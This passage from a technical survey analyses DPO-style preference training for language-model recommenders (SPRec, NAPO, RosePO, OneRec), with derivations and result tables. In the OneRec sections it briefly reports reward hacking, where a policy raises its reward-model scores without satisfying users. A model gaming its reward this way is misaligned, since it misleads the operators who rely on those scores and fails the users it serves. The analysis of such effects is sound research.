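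DynamicPO clearly improves DMPO with 15 negatives. On Last.fm, the gain was 8 points in the original run and 9 in the repeat, and it was 11 points with Llama 3 and 5 with Qwen2.5. Adding DynamicPO to S-DPO gained only about half a point on each dataset, which is 12 test cases on Last.fm, as one would expect if S-DPO's softmax already does most of the selection. Plain S-DPO also performs as well as DMPO with DynamicPO on all three datasets, so someone who has trouble with DMPO could switch to S-DPO's loss instead.

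Fifteen negatives is also a poor setting for two of the three losses. DMPO scored 0.633 on Last.fm with three negatives, and against that score DynamicPO's gain falls from 8 points to 3. Plain MPPO with five negatives scored 0.692, the same as MPPO with DynamicPO. Trying a few numbers of negatives is ordinary tuning, and on this dataset it achieved much of what DynamicPO did, although picking the best score from each curve favours the plain losses a little.

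Hu and colleagues also removed the parts of DynamicPO one at a time from the DMPO version, and tried the simpler rule of always keeping the three most probable negatives.

| Variant | LastFM | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DynamicPO | 0.6661 | 0.6728 | 0.6990 |
| Without the rule for negatives that outrank the chosen title | 0.6621 | 0.6644 | 0.6914 |
| Without clustering | 0.6549 | 0.6594 | 0.6830 |
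| Without a separate β for each negative | 0.6593 | 0.6678 | 0.6913 |
| Without any selection | 0.5884 | 0.5365 | 0.6383 |
| Three most probable negatives | 0.6492 | 0.6645 | not run |

Selection accounts for nearly all the improvement. The separate β adds less than a point on each dataset with selection, and almost nothing without it. Removing either half of the selection rule lowers performance by at most 1.6 points, because the other half still discards most easy negatives.

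On Last.fm, cutting the number of negatives from 15 to three raised DMPO's score by 4.8 points, and choosing the three most probable ones added another 1.6. Most of the recovery therefore came from averaging over fewer titles, not from finding the hardest ones. DynamicPO's adaptive choice scored higher than this simple rule by 1.7 points on Last.fm and 0.8 on Goodreads, but these differences are no larger than those between repeated runs.

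The extra computation increased training time by only 0.85% on average across three language models, from 62.58 to 63.11 hours of A100 GPU time. However, the program still has to evaluate all 15 negatives before it can discard most of them, while DMPO with three negatives evaluates only those three.

### Hard negatives beyond first place

Hit Ratio@1 on a short list can fail to detect harm from concentrating on hard negatives. Many recommenders pass hundreds of candidates to a second model for final ranking, so it matters whether the right item is among them. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that recommends office products by generating a short code for each item. After supervised fine-tuning, the user's next purchase was among the model's top 500 of 3,459 products 52.8% of the time.

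DPO with one negative from the model's own top candidates lowered this share by an average of 4.1 points over three runs and did not improve the top of the list. With random negatives the share barely changed (+0.3 points), although shorter candidate lists lost up to 2.2 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between users. Black ink is a plausible purchase for many people, so it is often the rejected item in training for someone who bought something else. Because one network serves everybody, the ink's score also falls for similar users who do buy it next.

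DynamicPO uses much milder negatives. If it draws 15 at random from the 4,606 artists in the Last.fm data, even the most probable will rank about 290th on average. The loss of good candidates may therefore be smaller, but a test with 20 wrong items and one right answer could not detect it.

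## SPRec and NAPO: how the rejected items shape popularity bias

S-DPO draws its negatives evenly from the catalogue, so training rejects a best-seller about as often as an obscure title, although users choose the best-seller far more often. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *SPRec* that this imbalance gives DPO a popularity bias, a tendency to recommend popular items too often. In an extreme case from their experiments, SASRec, a conventional recommender, trained on only 4,096 examples and then gave all 1,000 test users on Steam the same game as its first recommendation.

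### What DPO learns from chosen and rejected items

Fix one history x. Let p(y) be the share of users with this history who choose item y next, and q(y) the probability that the training program draws y as the rejected item. For two items a and b, a pair with a chosen and b rejected has probability p(a)q(b), and the reverse pair has probability p(b)q(a). Among all pairs of these two items, a therefore wins with a frequency of

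p(a)q(b) / ( p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a) ).

The DPO loss is lowest when the predicted preference, σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)), equals this frequency. Taking log-odds of both sides gives

r̂(a) − r̂(b) = log( p(a)/q(a) ) − log( p(b)/q(b) ).

The best implicit reward is thus log(p/q) plus a constant. Since the implicit reward is also β · log(π/π_ref), the ideal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( p(y)/q(y) )^(1/β).

Gao and colleagues prove the same formula by setting the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero. It also holds for S-DPO, which compares one chosen item with several negatives in a softmax. Each candidate's chance of being the chosen one is proportional to p/q, so adding more random negatives does not change the ideal policy.

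Suppose that three items have choice shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference policy these shares.

| Source of the negatives | β | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| Same shares as the choices | any | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

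With uniform negatives, popularity affects the trained policy through both the reference policy and the pairs. Gao and colleagues describe the problem for β between 0 and 1, but the first row shows that a larger β weakens it without removing it.

Like DPO's derivation, the formula assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted policy and complete training. It also assumes that the negative is drawn independently of the chosen item. If the program redraws whenever the negative matches the chosen item, the last row becomes 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05 at β = 1, but redrawing has a negligible effect in a large catalogue where no item has a big share.

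Even under these assumptions, a sharper distribution does not necessarily change what users see. In the first three rows the order of the items stays the same, so a recommender that always shows the most probable item would show the same one before and after DPO. Also, p describes people with a particular history, and their favourite item may be obscure. The sharpening is a problem when the system samples its recommendations, or when the model has so little information about individual users that its predictions mostly reflect general popularity.

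Gao and colleagues tested a case of this kind, with 100 items in five popularity groups and no user histories. After SFT, the recommendations leaned slightly towards the most popular group. After DPO with random negatives, nearly all of them came from that group.

If negatives are instead drawn according to overall popularity, p/q measures how much more these users want an item than the average user does. Suppose the overall shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while users with this history choose the items in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives the items probabilities of 0.31, 0.62 and 0.07. The second item overtakes the first, which makes the recommendation more distinctive but less likely to match the user's next choice.

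### SPRec: rejecting the model's own recommendations

SPRec uses the model's own recommendations as negatives. The idea comes from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which introduced SPIN, a method that trains a language model to prefer human-written answers to its own earlier ones. The old policy is then both the reference and the source of negatives, so the formula becomes

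π_new ∝ π_old · ( p/π_old )^(1/β).

With β = 1, π_old cancels and the new policy equals p. For other values, each round multiplies the difference between log π and log p by 1 − 1/β, up to an additive constant. The difference halves with β = 2, but with β = 0.1 it changes sign and becomes nine times as large. If a model gave the three items probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a full round at β = 0.1 would raise the second item's probability to 0.98. In practice, training stops long before the minimum, which limits this overshooting. Once the policy matches p, further rounds don't change it, so self-play can remove popularity bias added by training but not the popularity differences in users' actual choices.

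Gao and colleagues used a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and ran five rounds, each on a random half of the 4,096 training examples. A round has three steps:

1. The current model recommends an item for each history, and this becomes the rejected item.
2. The program fine-tunes the model on the chosen items for one pass.
3. It then runs DPO on the pairs for one pass.

If the model recommends an item with probability 0.2 from a catalogue of 10,000, that item is 2,000 times as likely to serve as a negative as it would be under uniform sampling.

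The tests ranked the whole catalogue for about 1,000 users per dataset. In the table, "distinct items" is the number of different first recommendations divided by the number of users. "Top-three share" is the proportion of recommendations that go to the three most recommended items. The category gap measures how far the mix of recommended genres differs from the mix in users' histories, and Hit Ratio@5 is the share of users whose next item was among the top five recommendations.

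| Dataset | Training | Distinct items | Top-three share | Category gap | Hit Ratio@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | SFT only | 0.196 | 0.271 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| MovieLens | SFT and DPO, random negatives | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| MovieLens | SPRec | 0.281 | 0.151 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Goodreads | SFT only | 0.135 | 0.297 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| Goodreads | SFT and DPO, random negatives | 0.138 | 0.338 | 0.019 | 0.042 |
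| Goodreads | SPRec | 0.209 | 0.217 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| CDs and vinyl | SFT only | 0.314 | 0.236 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| CDs and vinyl | SFT and DPO, random negatives | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| CDs and vinyl | SPRec | 0.386 | 0.167 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Steam | SFT only | 0.222 | 0.391 | 0.062 | 0.079 |
| Steam | SFT and DPO, random negatives | 0.286 | 0.253 | 0.035 | 0.086 |
| Steam | SPRec | 0.293 | 0.256 | 0.037 | 0.091 |

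Self-play negatives made recommendations more varied on three datasets, cutting the top-three share by about a third compared with random negatives, but made almost no difference on Steam. Gao and colleagues also report better accuracy, but the evidence is weak. SPRec found the right item for 10 more users than random negatives did on MovieLens and for 9 fewer on Goodreads, and both differences are within sampling error. Over all four datasets, the totals are 176 users for SPRec and 172 for random negatives, so accuracy was about the same.

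The table also shows that DPO with random negatives does not always concentrate recommendations. Compared with SFT alone, it raised the top-three share on Goodreads and CDs but lowered it on MovieLens and Steam, and it increased the number of distinct items on all four. Perhaps the extra training also helped this small model use the histories, which would make its recommendations differ more between users.

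Without the SFT step, the top-three share on MovieLens fell to 0.084, but the number of correct recommendations also fell, from 38 to 18. Variety alone is easy to achieve, since picking items at random would produce it. The drop in accuracy may be a case of likelihood displacement, which the SFT step counteracts.

SPRec was slightly more accurate than S-DPO in a later comparison by Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. Its NDCG@10 was 0.0602 against 0.0578 for S-DPO on toys, 0.1139 against 0.1082 on industrial supplies, and 0.0247 against 0.0233 on Yelp. They criticize SPRec for drawing its negatives from a frozen model, because the negatives go out of date as the policy changes. Their own reinforcement learning method samples from the current policy. Starting from a fine-tuned model, it beat SPRec on toys and Yelp but scored lower on industrial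 supplies, at 0.1113. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison does not show how much fresh negatives help.

Changing the negatives does not directly address every cause of popularity bias. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) finds that recommenders that generate an item's code token by token amplify the bias at each step, more strongly at later tokens. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) addresses bias that a model learns from a teacher model by choosing teachers according to the target item's popularity.

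### SimPO: a loss without a reference policy

Removing the reference policy is another way to stop popularity from counting twice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had proposed this for chat models, for other reasons. Their loss is

L = −average of log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer has to win. The score is β times the average log-probability per token, which is close to what a model maximizes when it generates text. DPO's implicit reward can disagree with this average. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly.

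Dividing by length is essential in chat. Without it, the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. SimPO used about 20% less time and 10% less memory than an ordinary DPO program, although a DPO program that runs the reference model separately can match the memory saving. Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data. They warn that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

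Leaving out π_ref changes a recommender's ideal policy. Without the length division and the margin, the ideal policy is proportional to (p/q)^(1/β), which equals p when the negatives are uniform and β = 1. The margin restores some of the sharpening. With one negative per pair and γ = 1, two items that users choose in a ratio of 2:1 have ideal odds of 3.3:1.

### NAPO: sharing negatives between users

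NAPO (negative-aware preference optimization) combines the S-DPO softmax with a score that has no reference policy, s = β · log π(y|x). Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, omit SimPO's length division, which slightly lowered accuracy in their tests. The loss can be written as

L = average of log( 1 + e^γ · Σ_l exp( s_l − s_w ) ).

A margin of 1 therefore has the same effect as counting every negative 2.72 times.

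The sum covers the user's own negatives and those of similar users in the same batch. In a batch of 16 users with three negatives each, scoring all 48 rejected titles after every history would take 768 evaluations. NAPO instead scores each title once, after the history of the user it was drawn for, and reuses the result. It uses SASRec's internal representations of the histories to determine which users are similar. According to the paper, sharing increases the negatives per user from three to 33, or from 19 to 209. At the published settings, these totals imply that each user receives negatives from 10 of the 15 others in the batch, so the similarity filter excludes only five.

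Reusing a rejected title's score from another user's history is a questionable substitute for scoring that title again with the current user's history. The loss then compares scores based on two different histories, so the model never learns how the current user would rank the chosen and rejected titles. This also breaks the derivation of DPO, because the partition function cancels only between answers to the same prompt.

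Sharing, however, strengthens the push on the chosen title. If every negative scores 3 points below it and we ignore the margin, three negatives give the example a gradient weight of 0.13, while 33 give it 0.62. Raising the margin by log 11, or 2.4, would have the same effect on this weight without sharing. The ablations do not include a fixed margin that large, so we cannot tell from them whether the borrowed titles themselves matter.

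Ding and colleagues adjust the margin for each batch according to SASRec's confidence that the negatives are real:

γ = γ₀ · [ 1 + α · ( average confidence − R₀ ) ].

Here γ₀ = 1, α = 0.3 and R₀ is a running average of earlier batches. Confidence lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for items that SASRec scores as less relevant to the user. If a batch is 0.1 above the running average, the margin rises from 1 to 1.03. All negatives in the batch share this margin, so it gives no special protection to a title that is probably a false negative.

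The table shows Hit Ratio@1 for Llama 2 on the same kind of short candidate lists as in the S-DPO tests.

| Method | Goodreads | LastFM |
|---|---|---|
| S-DPO | 0.6661 | 0.6448 |
| S-DPO without a reference policy | 0.6727 | 0.6501 |
| S-DPO with shared negatives | 0.7408 | 0.6857 |
| NAPO without shared negatives | 0.6727 | 0.6549 |
| NAPO with a fixed margin | 0.7241 | 0.6797 |
| NAPO | 0.7458 | 0.6961 |

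On Steam, NAPO scored 0.8220 and S-DPO scored 0.6703. This difference is too large to be sampling error, and nearly all of it comes from sharing. The adaptive margin adds about two points, which is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment but still within the noise.

NAPO fitted 19 sampled negatives into GPU memory that could hold only 15 with S-DPO. With equal numbers of sampled negatives, training took 4.2 hours instead of 5.5 on LastFM and 20 instead of 25 on Steam. Ding and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to sharing negatives, but sharing doesn't add to or remove any of the evaluations S-DPO would have made. The 20% to 24% reduction is about what Meng and colleagues achieved by dropping the reference model.

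To measure popularity bias, Ding and colleagues subtract the average log-popularity of the items in a user's history from the log-popularity of the recommended item. If the history consists of books with 100 readers each and the recommended book has 1,000, the result is log 10, or 2.3. Both S-DPO and NAPO reduced this measure compared with SFT, and NAPO reduced it more.

The result for S-DPO seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' argument, since S-DPO uses random negatives. But the model in this test chose from about 20 listed items, whereas Gao and colleagues' models could recommend anything in the catalogue. As a model gets better at finding the right item on a short list, the average popularity of its picks moves towards that of the items users chose. Better accuracy could therefore explain both reductions, and the test provides little evidence about whether a few items would dominate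 recommendations from a full catalogue.

### The risk of rejecting what users like

Like other hard negatives, SPRec's are likely to include false negatives. These do no harm in the ideal case, where negatives follow the same distribution as choices. People with the same history then choose each item as often as it appears as a negative, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. But real datasets rarely contain the same history twice, so the cancellation depends on similar users, and training may push down an item that a particular user would have loved. Huang and colleagues' RoDPO spreads this risk over more items by sampling negatives at random from the top 50.

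Liao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RosePO*, instead allow for wrong labels in the loss. With m for the margin between the implicit rewards, their loss for one pair is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

Here ε is the estimated probability that the user really prefers the rejected item. This technique is called label smoothing. If ε is 0.3, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference is 0.7, so training stops widening the margin at 0.85. RosePO computes a separate ε for each pair from SASRec's scores for the two items, as e^(s_l) / (e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)). For someone who watches romantic films, *Before Sunrise* gets a higher ε as the rejected item than *Toy Story* does. The best margin is then s_w − s_l, so the language model learns to reproduce SASRec's preferences between the two items.

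Liao and colleagues used titles that the fine-tuned model had ranked above the right one as negatives, and random titles where it had made no such mistake. The table gives Hit Ratio@1 for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five runs.

| Training after SFT | MovieLens | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4674 | 0.5165 | 0.5105 |
| SimPO | 0.3389 | 0.4369 | 0.3211 |
| DPO | 0.4484 | 0.5092 | 0.4669 |
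| DPO with the same ε for every pair | 0.4821 | 0.5131 | 0.4744 |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 0.5011 | 0.5344 | 0.5293 |
| RosePO | 0.5053 | 0.5398 | 0.5322 |

Plain DPO made the model worse on all three datasets, while RosePO made it better. Liao and colleagues take this as evidence of false negatives. But adding an SFT term worked almost as well without estimating which labels were wrong, so much of the damage may have come from chosen titles losing probability.

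SimPO did poorly, but in NAPO's experiments S-DPO did as well without a reference policy as with one. The reference-free S-DPO used random negatives and did not divide by length, and either difference could explain the contrast.

With RosePO's label smoothing, hard negatives were also only slightly better than random ones. They raised Hit Ratio@1 by 4.2 points on MovieLens (four films), 1.1 points on Goodreads and 0.4 points on Steam.

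Correcting for false negatives can work against correcting for popularity. SASRec may overrate popular items, as it did when it recommended one game to everyone. A popular negative would then get a high ε in RosePO, which keeps the item from being pushed down even when the user has no interest in it. NAPO's confidence score has the same weakness, though the score has only a small effect on the margin.

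Liao and colleagues also tried a mixture of the model's mistakes, popular items and items similar in meaning to the user's history. Their popularity measure, which Ding and colleagues later used, fell from 0.246 to 0.174 on Steam and hardly changed on MovieLens. It fell from −0.258 to −0.330 on Goodreads, where the fine-tuned model was already recommending less popular books than its users tended to read, so the mixture took the recommendations further from their habits. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) argues for matching recommendations to each user's taste for popular items, and finds that methods that reduce the popularity of recommendations for everyone make the mismatch worse.

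## OneRec and other systems whose preference pairs are scored by a model

SPRec and NAPO take the preferred item from a user's record and then look for an item to reject. OneRec, which the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced in February 2025, instead generates whole lists of videos, and a second model picks the best and worst lists to form the preference pair. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested the system on live traffic in an app with hundreds of millions of daily users, so their results include how people responded to the recommendations.

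Large recommenders usually work in stages. The first retrieves candidates from the catalogue, the second narrows them down and the third ranks those that remain. A later stage cannot recover a good video that an earlier one dropped. OneRec replaces the stages with one generative model, which takes a user's last 256 videos as input and generates a list of five new ones.

### Videos as short codes

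OneRec generates recommendations from a vocabulary of codes, because one token per video would be unmanageable in a catalogue of billions. Each video has a semantic ID, a sequence of three codes that reflects its content. Each position in the sequence has its own codebook of 8,192 codes, so 24,576 codes provide about 550 billion combinations.

To assign the codes, the program first represents each video as a vector. It finds the nearest entry in the first codebook and subtracts it, then repeats this on the remainder with the second and third codebooks. Suppose the vector is a single number, 7.3, and the codebooks are (0, 5, 10), (−2, 0, 2) and (−0.3, 0, 0.3). The nearest entry in the first codebook is 5, which leaves 2.3. The nearest in the second is 2, which leaves 0.3, and 0.3 is an entry in the third. The video's ID is (2, 3, 3), the positions of the three entries in their codebooks. A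 similar video at 6.9 gets (2, 3, 2), so the two share their first two codes.

DPO works on such codes just as it does on words, as in the office-product recommender that Chen and colleagues tested.

OneRec finds probable lists with beam search, which extends many partial sequences in parallel and keeps only the 128 most probable at each step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Token Generation to Item Ranking* that this can discard the best items. For example, one first code might have a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over ten videos, and another a probability of 0.4, all of it on one video. A beam that keeps a single code would drop the second, although its video is more than six times as likely as any of the others. A wider beam makes such losses rarer, but a list dropped from the beam can never enter a preference pair.

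### A pair from 128 lists

A labeler can compare two summaries side by side, but a Kuaishou user who opens the app sees only one list, so nobody knows how that user would have responded to a different one. According to *Rank-GRPO* (2025), DPO recommenders mostly pick single items from a short set of candidates because of a related obstacle, the difficulty of defining a preference between two ranked lists.

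Deng and colleagues leave the definition to a reward model. It combines each video in a list with the user's history, lets the videos influence one another's representations, and predicts the session's watch time and the probabilities of a view, a follow and a like. It learns from real sessions, where these outcomes are known. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Train OneRec to reproduce good sessions, such as those in which the user watched at least five videos or liked or shared one.
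2. For a random 1% of the training examples, generate 128 lists by beam search.
3. Score the lists with the reward model. The highest-scoring list becomes the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output.
4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss plus the loss from step 1. The other 99% of examples contribute only the loss from step 1.
5. Make the updated model the new reference policy and the new source of lists, and repeat from step 2.

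Deng and colleagues call this iterative preference alignment (IPA). Raising the share in step 2 from 1% to 5% takes five times as much GPU computation to generate lists, and they found that 1% achieved about 95% of the best performance.

Replacing the reference policy each round loosens its hold. If every round reached the RLHF optimum for the same reward r, each would multiply the policy by exp(r/β), and after T rounds the result would be

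π_T ∝ π_0 · exp( T · r/β ).

If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, ten rounds with β = 1 would produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. The reference policy then limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total, so the loss on real sessions has to keep the model from drifting.

Choosing the highest and lowest of 128 scores also selects for the reward model's errors. If the scores are normally distributed and half of their variance is error, the top list scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and on average half of that lead is error. The preferred list is still probably better than the rejected one, but training repeatedly reinforces whatever the reward model tends to overrate.

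### Same judge, different losses

Deng and colleagues compared IPA with seven existing losses on the same 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows the reward model's predictions for some of these losses. "Average" and "best" refer to the paper's mean and maximum scores, presumably over the lists generated for a user. IPO is the alternative to DPO that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed.

| Preference training | Watch time, average | Watch time, best | Likes, average | Likes, best |
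|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0991 | 0.1529 | 0.0360 | 0.0660 |
| DPO | 0.1014 | 0.1595 | 0.0351 | 0.0644 |
| IPO | 0.0979 | 0.1528 | 0.0350 | 0.0654 |
| SimPO | 0.0995 | 0.1536 | 0.0360 | 0.0659 |
| S-DPO | 0.1021 | 0.1575 | 0.0361 | 0.0659 |
| IPA | 0.1025 | 0.1933 | 0.0397 | 0.1203 |

IPA raised the best watch-time score by 26% and the best like score by 82%. The paper's text gives these gains as 4.04% and 5.43%, which are the differences in percentage points. The averages hardly changed. IPA's average watch time is 0.0004 above that of S-DPO, while the published spread around each figure is roughly 0.01. A user who sees one list benefits from a better best list only if the system can identify that list.

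IPA and DPO use the same loss, so the gap between them must come from the choice of pairs and the repeated rounds. The comparison also favours IPA, because the same reward model selects its pairs and scores the results. As in NVIDIA's comparison, the table can show that IPA raises the reward model's scores, but not that users would prefer its lists.

### The online test

Kuaishou sent 1% of the traffic on the app's main page to OneRec and compared these users with users of the existing multi-stage system.

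| Model | Total watch time | Average view duration |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec, 0.1 billion parameters | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| OneRec, 1 billion parameters | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| OneRec, 1 billion parameters, with IPA | +1.68% | +6.56% |

The paper reports a 1.6% gain in watch time for the whole system. Preference training contributed 0.47 percentage points of that gain, or 28%, and the rest came from the generative model without preference training. Enlarging the model from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters added 0.64 points, more than preference training did.

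Deng and colleagues give no error margins. In a later test with 5% of traffic, Kuaishou treated a 0.1% change in time spent in the app as statistically significant. With a fifth of that traffic, the threshold would be about 0.22%, so the 0.47-point effect is probably real if watch time is about as noisy as time spent in the app. The effect combines DPO and the reward model, since no test group used the reward model without DPO.

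Total watch time rose 1.68% and time per video rose 6.56%, so if both columns cover the same views, people watched about 4.6% fewer videos. By the same calculation, the drop without IPA would be 3.6%. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that the model was weaker on interactions such as likes.

### Kuaishou's move to reinforcement learning

Four months later, Kuaishou's OneRec team had replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a new version that generates single videos instead of lists. The report's main argument for reinforcement learning is that a model trained to imitate past sessions learns from what the old recommender chose to show, so it cannot do much better than that recommender. To do better, it has to learn from videos it proposes itself. This argument does not apply to IPA, which also trained on OneRec's own proposals. The team gives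 no reason for abandoning DPO and does not test it against the new method.

The new method, early clipped GRPO (ECPO), is a variant of GRPO, the online method that Li compared with DPO on school mathematics. Here each group consists of videos generated for one user, and a reward model scores them. A video's advantage A is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. In plain GRPO, the push on each video, which is downward if A is negative, is proportional to

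A · π(video) / π_old(video),

where π_old is the policy that generated the group. GRPO stops pushing a good video once this ratio exceeds a limit of 1 + ε, but it has no such limit for bad videos. If a bad video's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.01 since sampling, the downward push is ten times the normal size, and pushes like this can make training unstable. ECPO caps the ratio at 1 + ε + 0.1, which is 1.3 for an ε of 0.2. It has no KL penalty, because supervised training on real sessions continues alongside it.

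ECPO made the most difference when the system generated few candidates. The next table shows the change in time spent in the app compared with the old recommender. The reward here was only the predicted probability of a view.

| Videos generated per request | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.10% | +0.39% |
| 128 | +1.11% | +1.49% |
| 512 | +1.66% | +1.75% |

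At 512 videos, the number Kuaishou uses in production, the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.09 points, just below the company's threshold for significance. A better-trained model and a wider search both help find high-scoring videos, so improving one reduces the benefit of improving the other. With a reward that combined several kinds of engagement, reinforcement learning raised time spent by 0.26% on the main app and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app.

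Another test compared training samples drawn from the current policy with samples from a frozen pretrained model. Using the current policy raised the predicted view rate by 5.6%, but the gain in app time over the old system rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team attributes the gap to slight reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its reward model scores without satisfying users to the same degree.

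Reinforcement learning also caused a form of likelihood displacement because, like DPO, it lowers the probability of rejected outputs. Most combinations of three codes match no video, and after ECPO training more than half of the generated IDs were such invalid combinations. Lowering the probability of bad videos had shifted probability to the output the model already ranked highest, leaving other real videos about as unlikely as meaningless codes. An extra reward for valid IDs raised validity to 95% when applied to five outputs chosen at random from 128. When the reward was applied to the five most probable outputs instead, the model produced valid IDs only at the top of its list.

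In the main online test, the trained model alone did no better than the old recommender. Time in the app rose by only 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on Kuaishou Lite, and likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%. When the reward model was also used to select among the generated videos before users saw them, time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and likes rose too. So most of the reward model's value in this test came from using it to select videos for users. The February paper describes no such selection step, so its 0.47 points are hard to compare with these results.

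### Replacing the reward model with users

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (August 2025) gives two reasons for relying less on a reward model. Generating and scoring extra videos takes so much computation that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users, and a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. By then OneRec was serving a quarter of all requests, so the team could learn from how people reacted to its recommendations.

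Its new reward depends on watch time, corrected for video length. If someone watches 20 seconds of a half-minute video, the program compares this with how long the same user watched earlier videos of similar length, and gives the video a percentile. In each training batch, the quarter of videos with the highest percentiles get an advantage of +1. Videos that the user explicitly disliked get −1, and the rest have no effect.

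The team also changed how training treats disliked videos. For a video with probability π, the gradient under ECPO is ∇π/π when the ratio is 1, which the team describes as exploding when π is small. The new method, gradient-bounded policy optimization (GBPO), divides ∇π by at least 1 − π instead, which lowers the multiplier from 1,000 to about 1 when π = 0.001. But in a softmax ∇π is itself proportional to π, so the gradient with respect to the score that enters the softmax is about 1 under ECPO and 0.001 under GBPO. Measured this way, ECPO's gradient does not explode, but it stays near 1 even for a video that the model would almost never recommend.

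Three test groups used OneRec-V2 with different rewards. Their results, relative to the first OneRec, were:

| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app, Kuaishou | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Time in the app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |

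User feedback increased time in the app by 0.03 to 0.05 points more than the reward model did, too little to count as significant by Kuaishou's standard. The reward model did much better on likes and comments, which are among the outcomes it predicts. The main reason to drop it is therefore that user feedback takes less computation, since it requires no extra videos and no second model.

The source of the feedback mattered more. When OneRec trained only on responses to the old system's recommendations, video views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. When the same number of training examples also included responses to OneRec's own recommendations, views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. But training on responses to its own recommendations may narrow what a system recommends. In a separate test where OneRec-V2 handled every request, likes on Kuaishou rose by 15% but views of newly uploaded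 videos fell by 45%, which the team calls a critical challenge.

Other groups have also moved away from DPO. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, uses GRPO on the grounds that preference losses learn from old samples and may stop improving too early. *TAGR* (2026), a system for live-streaming advertisements, applies GRPO only intermittently, because feedback goes stale and continuous updates can be unstable. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) identifies a limitation shared by DPO and these methods: they train one policy for all of a platform's goals.

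### A reference policy that keeps learning

Kuaishou researchers used DPO again in January 2026, this time with users' answers to a satisfaction survey. Watch time is an indirect sign of satisfaction, so the app sometimes asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears in about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people respond, so the app gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes how to use these answers in a ranking model that learns continuously from clicks and watch time.

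The researchers object that standard DPO measures the policy against a frozen model and trains on a fixed set of pairs. Users' interests change, so both go out of date. As the reference they use a second network that learns from the questionnaire answers while the main ranking model learns from behaviour. For a video x⁺ that a user found satisfying and a less satisfying x⁻, the margin in the DPO loss is

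β · [ log( ŷ(x⁺)/ŷ(x⁻) ) − log( ŝ(x⁺)/ŝ(x⁻) ) ],

where ŷ is the main model's output and ŝ the questionnaire network's. The DPO loss changes only the main model.

This reference works differently from a frozen copy of the starting policy because the questionnaire network has learned from the same answers that supply the pairs, so those answers influence training twice. Suppose the main model's log-ratio is 1 and β is 0.1. If the network's log-ratio is 2, the margin is −0.1 and the pair has a gradient weight of 0.52. If the network orders the pair wrongly, with a log-ratio of −2, the margin is 0.3 and the weight falls to 0.43. Training therefore gives slightly more weight to pairs that the network already orders correctly, and pushes the main model to separate them more clearly than the network does. The reference also no longer keeps the main model near an earlier version of itself, so the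 loss on behavioural data has to do that.

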